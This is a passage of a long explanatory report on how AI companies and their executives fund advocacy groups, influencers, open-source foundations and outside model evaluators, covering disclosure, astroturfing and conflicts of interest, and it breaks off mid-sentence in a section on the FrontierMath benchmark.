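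Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* reports that some groups lent their support without realising that OpenAI was behind the coalition. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that learning of the funding gave "a very grimy feeling". The leader did not accuse the senders of outright lying but called their emails "pretty misleading". That seems fair, because the emails left out OpenAI's funding, the fact most likely to change a recipient's answer, even though they may have contained no false sentence, since Common Sense Media did sponsor the measure. OpenAI wanted the endorsement of child safety groups because they are not part of the industry, and some of them would have refused if OpenAI had asked openly.

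Common Sense Media (2026) gave a different account in its January announcement. Its founder, James Steyer, said, "We wrote this initiative to protect kids, and we welcome OpenAI's full support." He did not want competing measures to confuse voters. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the company found the partnership very appealing. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the coalition.

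Other groups objected to the measure itself. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined child safety advocates in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it because its protections were too narrow and it limited families' ability to sue. At least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom to support a state bill on chatbots and children, this time under its own letterhead, as it could have done in February.

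### Build American AI

Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the AI company Perplexity. Its nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that promotes federal rules for AI in place of state ones. A person familiar with the plans said Build American AI would spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

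FEC records show that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. That would cover at most 5% of the planned advertising, and the nonprofit doesn't have to name who paid for the rest.

Build American AI advertises a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar a name. The people on the list are mostly real, but entering an email address under an advert about beating China is a weak sign of commitment. Transformer has ties to the opposing camp, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is backed by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. But its figures come from Google's and Meta's advertising data, which anyone can check.

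In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on the threat from Chinese AI. She had received one of the offers herself. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign for Build American AI, told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Viewers did not learn who was paying for the videos. SM4 looked for women who posted about family and lifestyle to left-of-centre audiences. *The Influence Machine* recounts that the agency supplied sample scripts, one of which ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

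A creator who labels such a video as an advert tells viewers that somebody paid, but not who. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* followed tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers on X, who had probably been paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship. One was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, but readers would still have needed to know that the group is linked to Brockman and Andreessen. Model Republic inferred the payments from the links, not from invoices. It belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' conduct.

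The Midas Project also caught a contractor for Build American AI using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. Hiring a contractor can hide a funder and also let it truthfully deny knowing what the contractor did.

### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

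In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman's donations were personal, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has any view into its operations. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", it added. It also asked groups that campaign on AI not to use astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement) and promised to make its own case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". Less than four months earlier, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition had been leaving OpenAI's name out of its emails.

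Critics doubt the statement mainly because of who set up and paid for Leading the Future. Brockman gave it $25 million and told Wired that his political donations serve OpenAI's mission. Lehane helped set it up, though he says he is not involved in its daily work and has given it no feedback since it launched. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Teddy Schleifer of the New York Times observed that a company can disown an executive's personal donation or take credit for it, whichever suits it.

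In June, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied this. A donation to the super PAC would appear in FEC records, but Build American AI's donor list is private, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Leamer may have meant OpenAI's president, Brockman, in which case even the group's director didn't distinguish Brockman's money from the company's.

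Some evidence favours OpenAI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts, whereas Build American AI campaigns against state rules. According to an article posted by the Center for Political Accountability (2026), OpenAI employees questioned Lehane about Leading the Future at a meeting in May, and some donated to its opponents. OpenAI may well have no say over Leading the Future's adverts. But a congressman whom the group attacks will worry about annoying OpenAI, which benefits from that worry whether or not it wanted it.

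In February, Lehane gave another reason to believe the denial. He told CNN that OpenAI avoids PACs and 501(c)(4)s because it wants to control its own political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). The children's safety coalition is consistent with that explanation, since OpenAI's own lawyers had set up the committee.

### Anthropic and Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that wants stricter AI rules and was founded to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic announced gifts to it of $20 million each in February and July 2026. Anthropic named itself as the donor, gave its reasons and listed the policies it wanted. Child safety groups learned far less from the coalition's emails. In its February announcement, Anthropic said these policies are not for its own benefit, because they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Its opponents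 say the regulation would favour Anthropic over competitors. Both could be right if Anthropic can meet the new rules more cheaply than its rivals.

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, but neither organization disclosed this for about two months, while newspapers reported that Anthropic was funding election adverts. Anthropic explained the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer wrote that the silence had probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors believed it could spend Anthropic's money on elections.

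The restriction also does less than it seems to, because a gift for education can let the group spend more of its other money on elections. Suppose Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education and has $40 million from other donors. If election work has to stay under half of its spending, the group can spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections. Without Anthropic's gift, it could spend just under $20 million on them. And some "education" looks much like campaigning. One of the group's adverts said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

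Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, so more than $60 million had come from other donors, whom the group does not have to name. The group has three linked PACs: Public First; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. Voters would learn no more about AI from these names than from the name Think Big. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

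Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", but the only donor it had disclosed by the spring was a technology company worth $380 billion. Like Build American AI's use of the word "grassroots", this description makes the group look better by leaving out relevant facts.

### Creators paid to warn about AI

Groups that warn about AI pay creators too, and their published terms mostly concern subject matter. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco area, required fellows to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fellows could cover job losses as well as human extinction. Frame chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants, and they made over 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, by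 its own count in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*.

The Future of Life Institute, which also helps to fund the Tarbell fellowships, had paid for 30 creator projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In its *Digital Media Accelerator* terms, it requires every creator to disclose its support but does not state whether it reads scripts before publication. Since September it has given priority to videos on topics such as the harms of advanced AI and how people might lose control of it. A creator who thinks those dangers are exaggerated could apply, but would have little reason to expect funding.

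ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors videos on established channels. All the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, had 1.8 million views. Green told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsorship has not stopped him from publicly disagreeing with ControlAI. But far more people probably watched the episode than read his statement.

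Not all of this money is disclosed. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a September 2026 video that a lobbying group had offered her a large fee to warn that AI will destroy humanity. The group had already written the script and chosen the papers to cite, and would not reveal its funders, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site. She refused. Nobody has identified the group, so the story rests on her word, but the offer she describes is as bad as SM4's.

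Accusations of hidden funding can come from people with undisclosed interests of their own. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First, a group that wants AI regulation, of leaving its founders from the AI safety movement off its website. The Dossier is Jordan Schachtel's newsletter. Model Republic identifies him as a senior adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark money group linked to David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. The accusation may still be correct, and readers can check it against the website.

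### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company. All but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. The foundation was worth about $130 billion on paper in January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presents the tie as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. The tie also means that a grant recipient who hurts OpenAI's business reduces the foundation's wealth.

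In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, about $200,000 each on average. The money came from the same fund as some of OpenAI's newsroom grants. The foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out 5% of their assets a year. With assets of $130 billion, it would otherwise have to pay out $6.5 billion a year, though most of its wealth is in shares that it can't easily spend.

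One of the recipients, PICO California, received $450,000 for general support. It belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that criticises the company's structure. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities and that PICO would stay in the coalition. The foundation deserves some credit for funding a critic. But McKellar spoke only weeks after the announcement, and he also wants the foundation to give more, so PICO's next application will be a harder test of its independence.

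### The subpoenas

OpenAI has also used the courts against some of its critics. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it over its restructuring. In that case, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a small AI policy group. It demanded internal communications about their organising and funding, and looked for ties to Musk.

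Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether those funders owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. It is reasonable to ask this about any campaign group, including the one OpenAI was about to fund in California. The groups denied ties to Musk or Meta. OpenAI was suspicious partly because the chair of another group, CANI, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, which the elderly couple behind the company had named after the street.

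A small nonprofit has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond to a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide. Advocates told the Chronicle they saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Robert Ross, who had served on an advisory commission for OpenAI's nonprofit, called them "distressing". OpenAI has described them as a routine step in litigation.

No one knows whether the grants or the subpoenas have made nonprofits quieter. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, has kept criticising OpenAI in public, and PICO has promised to do the same. But reporters can quote only people who are willing to talk, and a charity that dropped a critical report to protect a grant or avoid legal fees would probably not announce it. A better test would compare what the 200 or so recipients say about OpenAI over the next few years with what rejected applicants say, much as researchers have done with other corporations'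 gifts.

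## What do AI companies get when they fund open source foundations?

Open source foundations are nonprofits that look after software whose code is published under a licence that lets anyone use, copy and change it. Volunteers and company employees write most of the code, and a foundation gives them support they would struggle to arrange alone. For example, the Apache Software Foundation (2026) runs servers for its projects, oversees their security, gives them legal protection and sets rules for how they make decisions, so that no project has to depend on a single company.

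AI companies use a lot of this software. It's FOSS's *Python Software Foundation Accepts $1.5 Million in Funding from Claude AI* points out that most toolkits for building AI models rely on the Python programming language. Many AI systems also move and store their data with Apache tools. A company that pays to keep such software secure gets something it needs, even if the foundation never praises it. But AI companies also have an interest in which features foundations build first, which technical standards they promote and whether they accept code written by AI.

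A plain donation gives the donor no continuing role. A membership is usually a recurring payment that comes with privileges, such as a contact on the board, a chance to discuss the foundation's plans for the next year, or a vote.

### Anthropic's gifts to Python and Apache

In January 2026 Anthropic promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which looks after the language and PyPI, the public index programmers download Python packages from. The foundation plans to build tools that automatically check every package uploaded to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. At present it mostly acts after someone reports a malicious package. The foundation told users on its forum that the money will also support core work such as community grants and running PyPI. It did not mention any board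 seat or vote for Anthropic.

A few months earlier, the foundation had turned down the same sum from the US government because of conditions about diversity programmes (Linuxiac, *Python Software Foundation Receives $1.5 Million From Anthropic*). In *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, Willison (2026), who calls the refusal "our decision", described Anthropic's gift as outstanding news in light of it. The refusal is good evidence that the foundation will turn down a large sum if it dislikes the terms. But the foundation had also just gone without $1.5 million when Anthropic made its offer, so it would have more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

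Apache announced a $1.5 million gift from Anthropic on 7 April, for infrastructure, security and community support. The next day the Apache Software Foundation (2026) launched a Responsible AI Initiative and named the gift as its first funding. The initiative will give Apache projects access to AI models and coding tools, support the projects that AI developers use most, and add an AI track to Apache's conference. Apache wants to raise $10 million for it and has invited AI companies to contribute models and tools as well as cash, much as some give computing credits to outside evaluators.

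FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) complained that an infrastructure grant had "quietly become seed money" for an AI project. Apache must have planned the initiative before it announced the gift, so it could have told readers about both on the first day. The two purposes overlap, since the initiative also covers Apache's security work, and there is no sign that Anthropic asked for it. The difference still matters to the donor, because better servers help all 350 or so Apache projects, whereas developers who get used to working with AI models may later pay for them. According to an earlier FOSS Force article, most donations to Apache go into a general fund. That article also asked whether Anthropic was giving back to the open source world or buying goodwill, though the company could be doing both.

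The initiative's other first donor, Alpha-Omega, gave $250,000. Alpha-Omega is a security fund within the Linux Foundation, a large nonprofit that hosts open source projects. Most of its backers are AI or cloud companies, including Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so having a second donor doesn't mean that Apache found money outside the AI industry.

### The $12.5 million for security

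Alpha-Omega also helps manage a much larger sum. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven donors belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google's parent company owns DeepMind. AWS said its share was $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, so the five groups may have contributed equally. Alpha-Omega had previously made just over $20 million in grants in total. It will share the new money with the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation body.

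The companies are paying partly to deal with a problem their own products cause. AI tools have made it easy to search code for security flaws, and project maintainers now receive more reports than they can check. AWS cited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found and validated more than 500 serious flaws in open source software. Many such reports are correct and useful, but somebody still has to read them and fix the code.

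Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that money alone would not solve "the problem that AI tools are causing". The Linux Foundation included his remark in the announcement of the gift, so the donors' involvement did not keep criticism of AI out of it. The donors' representatives were more inclined to present AI as the remedy. Stormy Peters of AWS said that the models creating the problem could also solve it, and Four Flynn of Google DeepMind mentioned his company's work on three security tools. They may well be right. But maintainers could also refuse AI-generated reports that nobody has checked, and a fund that AI companies pay for may be slower to suggest that.

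### Seats on the Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation openly sells a say in its newest AI venture, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). It launched the venture in December 2025 to host shared tools and standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to data and other software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a toolkit for building agents.

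Companies join at one of three paid levels. The table lists the Agentic AI Foundation's prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Dues | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at most eight members | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate someone for election to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Can join or chair working groups and nominate people for committees |
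| Associate | Free to approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies | No vote or board seat |

AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight Platinum places when the Agentic AI Foundation launched. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, and none of the other 297 could buy a guaranteed seat (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, is an Associate and has no vote. The eight Platinum members' dues total $2.8 million, as much as 560 of the smallest Silver members would pay.

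The board's chair, David Nalley, works at AWS, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists a Google manager as treasurer. Nalley wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that each Platinum member also has one seat on the technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch. Nalley did not say the same of the board. At another Linux Foundation fund, LF Decentralized Trust, board meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise.

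An earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page offered Platinum members "influence" over strategy, budget and new projects. By October it offered them "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy instead. Platinum members kept their guaranteed seats, so the gentler wording probably made little difference to their power.

Model Context Protocol (2025) says the board controls the budget and admits new projects, but each project keeps full control of its technical direction. Anthropic therefore can't use its Platinum seat to dictate what goes into MCP. It has less need to, because some of MCP's maintainers are Anthropic employees, including Paul Carleton, whom Nalley names. They would have a say in the standard even if Anthropic paid no dues.

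Users can gain from the arrangement too. In January 2026 the foundation launched an extension to MCP that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together. It lets developers build one interactive display, such as a chart or a form, that works in both ChatGPT and Claude.

The Linux Foundation calls the new body neutral. It is plausibly neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a seat each, but the claim is less convincing when applied to companies and the public. One of its working groups deals with "governance, risk and regulatory alignment". Platinum and Gold members chaired all the groups in February 2026, according to Nalley, and Silver members are now eligible to chair them too. If the governance group published advice on how governments should regulate AI agents, lawmakers would do well to read it as the view of an industry body, even if every member had acted in good faith.

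### Anthropic and Blender

Blender is a free program for 3D modelling and animation. Many of the artists who use it strongly dislike generative AI, because AI developers trained image generators on artists' work and because the results compete with it. In late April 2026 the Blender Foundation announced that Anthropic had become a Corporate Patron. Anthropic would pay €240,000 a year, enough to cover the salaries of about four Blender developers, according to *AI developer Anthropic becomes Blender’s latest Corporate Patron* (Thacker, 2026).

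The announcement linked to the Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy*, under which donors gain no decision-making power and membership "does not imply alignment" with a company's mission, products or strategy. The foundation sets its own priorities, but it may speed up or add to its plans when it receives a large donation. It also aims to balance corporate and individual money so that no donor gains too much leverage.

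Patrons do have a contact on the board, and the foundation consults corporate members about its annual plans for grants. According to the Blender Foundation's description of the fund, even the cheapest corporate membership, at €6,000 a year, includes strategic discussions and a chance to give feedback on the plan for future features. These arrangements don't let a company overrule the developers, but they give it access that an artist who donates €5 a month doesn't have.

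Users also noticed that the foundation's experimental arm, Blender Lab, had released a connector around the same time that lets Claude inspect Blender scenes and write scripts to change them. The foundation had said that Anthropic's money would support core development, such as the Python interface through which outside programs control Blender. Improvements there could make tools like the connector more useful, and would also help thousands of people who write add-ons by hand. The connector also works with other companies' models because Blender Lab built it on MCP.

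Some users called the deal smart, while others promised never to donate again or called it "bloody money". Francesco Siddi, who runs the foundation, initially defended the deal on a Blender live stream. According to 80 Level's *Blender CEO On Anthropic Funding*, he said it was "not an AI takeover" and that the money, like Meta's, had no strings attached. He asked people to keep donating as individuals because their money helps keep Blender independent.

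On 1 May, Siddi (2026) changed course in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies*. He apologised for not consulting contributors first and announced that Blender would take the money as a single donation. He promised stricter procedures for accepting donations and a clear position on generative AI, and said Blender had no plans to build generative AI into the program. Anthropic supported the change.

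The change to a one-off donation removed the board contact, the annual consultation and Anthropic's logo on the fund's website. It also ended the yearly payments, so Blender no longer has a renewal to protect. Blender kept the money, though Siddi's statement did not give the amount. Users can still install the connector. In a later thread, quoted in Thacker's *Anthropic’s patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation* (2026), Siddi said he personally saw no difference between Anthropic and the fund's other large corporate members. He explained that a logo or a point of contact could count as a relationship, whereas a donation needs no agreement.

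When Anthropic lost the consultation rights, it lost a way to press its views, but removing its logo mostly made the tie harder to see. The foundation's original announcement is still online with a note about the change, but the fund's list of members no longer shows that Anthropic paid. If anyone demonstrably influenced Blender that week, it was the users who threatened to stop donating.

### What would influence look like?

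There is no evidence that Anthropic's money has changed a technical decision at Python, Apache or Blender. FOSS Force and Thacker both looked at the gifts sceptically, but neither reported that a foundation had added or dropped a feature to please the company. However, the payments are recent, and the funding for Python runs until about the start of 2028.

Other Blender patrons show how funding can affect the roadmap. Wacom, which makes drawing tablets, raised its funding by €210,000 a year in 2025 as part of a partnership to develop Blender for Android tablets, according to CG Channel. When Apple became a patron in 2021, it also supplied engineering expertise, according to the Blender Foundation. Blender unveiled better support for Apple's computers at about the same time. The work suited both companies' products and also helped artists who own them. The funding policy permits this, since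 the foundation may have wanted the work anyway and the money let it happen sooner. But some other feature then has to wait, perhaps one that no company would pay for.

A programmer could run a similar check on Anthropic's gift. Blender published a new roadmap in May 2026 and its code is public, so the programmer could compare how much work goes into the Python interface before and after the donation. A sharp rise in changes that help AI tools but do little for people who write their own add-ons would suggest that the money had influenced Blender's priorities.

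A foundation might also please AI companies by keeping quiet about copyright. AI companies train models on open source code, which some programmers believe breaks its licences. In the public discussion of Blender's *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, one software engineer wanted to ban AI-assisted code for this reason, and a developer replied that nobody could enforce a ban. The second draft of the policy warns that reviewers may reject AI-generated code because of copyright risk. It also drops the first draft's general requirement to disclose AI use, but reviewers had already pointed out that they couldn't check such disclosures, so the change can be explained without donor influence.

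Apache also has licensing guidelines for contributors who use AI. These rules protect the foundations' own code from legal trouble. In its two April announcements, Apache does not mention whether AI companies should have trained on that code, which is a more awkward subject for a foundation that takes their money. The omission is weak evidence of the donors' influence, because few organisations criticise a donor while thanking it. It would be stronger evidence if a foundation had objected to such training before a gift and stopped afterwards.

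Interference with open source code is much harder to hide than interference with a podcast. Anyone can look up who made each change and read the discussion around it. If a company took over a project, the project's developers could copy the code and continue under another name, so the company would gain less from the takeover. These protections are better than any independence disclaimer because they work even if the foundation's leaders are dishonest.

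An open source project's public record shows the work that people did, but it might not show that a foundation dropped a feature from next year's plan after a call with a patron. Developers can leave with a copy of the code, but they would lose the salaries and servers that the foundation paid for. Blender could probably survive losing any one patron, since Thacker estimates that each provides about 7% of its funding. It would struggle if several left together, because corporate patrons are its largest source of money. Leaving would be even harder for the developers of a standard such as MCP, because few people would use their copy unless OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to support it.

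## Who pays for AI safety research and outside testing of models?

Nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model unless the company agrees. Outside evaluators therefore depend on the companies they judge for access, even if those companies pay them nothing.

### What evaluators need from the companies

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. A company can thus decide how much its evaluators know. After METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said greater access had helped it do "a more meaningful evaluation", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

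METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR could test those without asking permission, but only after their developers had released them.

Testing also takes a lot of computing power. If the companies stopped giving METR free tokens, it would have to buy them from the same companies at prices they set.

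Evaluators compete with AI companies for staff too. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR said it needed people who might otherwise work at the companies, and that rising pay there made hiring harder. METR now has more money, and its *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But a researcher who might want a job at OpenAI in two years still has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company, and rules about METR's funding can't remove that reason.

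### Should evaluators take payment?

METR does not charge for its evaluations. It used to accept donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding, but it now refuses donations from any employee of an AI company. The rule, as METR states it to donors, does not mention former employees or outside investors, some of whom own far more of a company than a junior engineer does. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its donors.

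Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, thinks evaluators should charge. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that testing should grow into an industry like other established ones, and it generally asks for "fair market value" for its work. It has published four rules to go with this:

- It refuses any fee that depends on what it finds.
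- It takes no grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test, apart from the contracts themselves.
- Anyone with a financial interest in a company sits out the evaluation of that company.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

METR relies on donations and doesn't charge fees, while Apollo charges companies for its work and won't take donations from those clients. There is a good case for fees, because donors have opinions too. METR asks for donations to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and some donors might lose interest if it kept finding little to worry about. It has still published reassuring findings, including one in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

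Evaluators paid by the companies they test may hesitate to report harsh findings if they want another contract. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in cash or computing credits, though some decline. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it promises that no payment ever depends on the results. Suppose an evaluator earns $500,000 a year from one company and hopes for five more years of work. It will get this year's fee whatever it finds, but a harsh report could cost it $2.5 million in future fees. Apollo's published rules don't limit how much of its income can come from a single company.

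Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, takes donations and commissions. Its *Funders* page lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024. Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it will keep full editorial independence and whether it can publish the results. It charges at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. The page gives amounts for nearly all its large donors but none for its clients, so readers can't work out what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

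Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations, and about 95% of the donations it itemises came from Coefficient Giving, which has given it $47.8 million since 2022. Epoch could probably survive losing OpenAI as a client, but it would have much more trouble replacing Coefficient Giving.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, because it expects them to do well if AI advances quickly, which is when its work will matter most. That is a sensible hedge, but Epoch's clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, and it gains a little if its findings make investors more optimistic. Apollo would exclude an employee who held shares in a company from evaluating that company, but Epoch can't do the same because the organization itself holds the shares.

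### Money at one remove

Companies can also pay into a fund that somebody else runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has an AI Safety Fund that combines company and philanthropic money to support outside research. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. A researcher with a grant from either fund can criticise Anthropic without having to ask it for the next grant.

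The government fund protects researchers better than the Forum's fund does. The Forum answers to its member companies, so pooling their money does little to protect a researcher whose findings threaten all of them. British ministers may want AI companies to invest in the UK, but they don't share in the companies' profits. Either fund would still shrink if a company took offence and stopped contributing.

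A proposal on Tech Policy Press calls for a similar fund to pay for assessments of AI models, because philanthropy is too small and unpredictable. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together to provide the first instalment. The fund would work better if the companies had to commit for several years, since otherwise any of them could leave after a bad result. The Forum may also be the wrong body to run it. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that outside assessments can "help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims" and mentions independent methods as another benefit, but a good assessment should also be able to show that a safety claim is wrong.

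Some company support goes straight to researchers. MATS trains people for careers in AI safety, and its *Financial Transparency* page lists a March 2026 gift from OpenAI of access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex, worth an estimated $120,000. The gift saves MATS money and gets future safety researchers used to OpenAI's products. Anthropic also runs a fellowship that pays outside researchers to do safety work with its staff as mentors. Fellows are free to reach their own conclusions, but Anthropic chooses who takes part.

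Philanthropists can also have a stake in AI companies. Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest donor, may have an interest in how Anthropic's models compare with OpenAI's, because its backer, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic. There is no sign that Moskovitz has acted on this interest, and his Anthropic investment is only part of his wealth. But Epoch's list of funders names Coefficient Giving without mentioning the connection. As shares in AI companies make more employees and investors rich, evaluators will find such money harder to avoid, and METR will forgo more of it by refusing employees' donations.

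### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch created to test AI models. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions. Under the agreement, Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

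Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the company's funding, but did not get it in time. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. In December, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, had scored below 2% in Epoch's tests, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). Shortly before the presentation, OpenAI let Epoch disclose the funding, and Epoch updated its paper to do so, but it still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

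In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier. He added that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train its models on the problems. Gary Marcus, the AI critic, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access when training o3, but had no reply by the time he published.

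The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and should have done so systematically. This was a worse failure than the late announcement to the public, because a mathematician who objected to working for an AI company could have refused if told. The child safety groups that endorsed OpenAI's coalition without knowing who paid for it also had no chance to refuse on those grounds.

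Epoch could truthfully have claimed editorial independence throughout, since it was free to publish any model's score, including a bad one for OpenAI. But OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could run its own models on the problems as often as it liked. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it could have gained from this access without doing so, for instance by testing several versions of a model and keeping the one that scored best.

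Epoch's remedy was to keep the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the other 250 than on these, OpenAI's access may have helped it. But 50 problems is a small sample. For a model that solves about a quarter of each set, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

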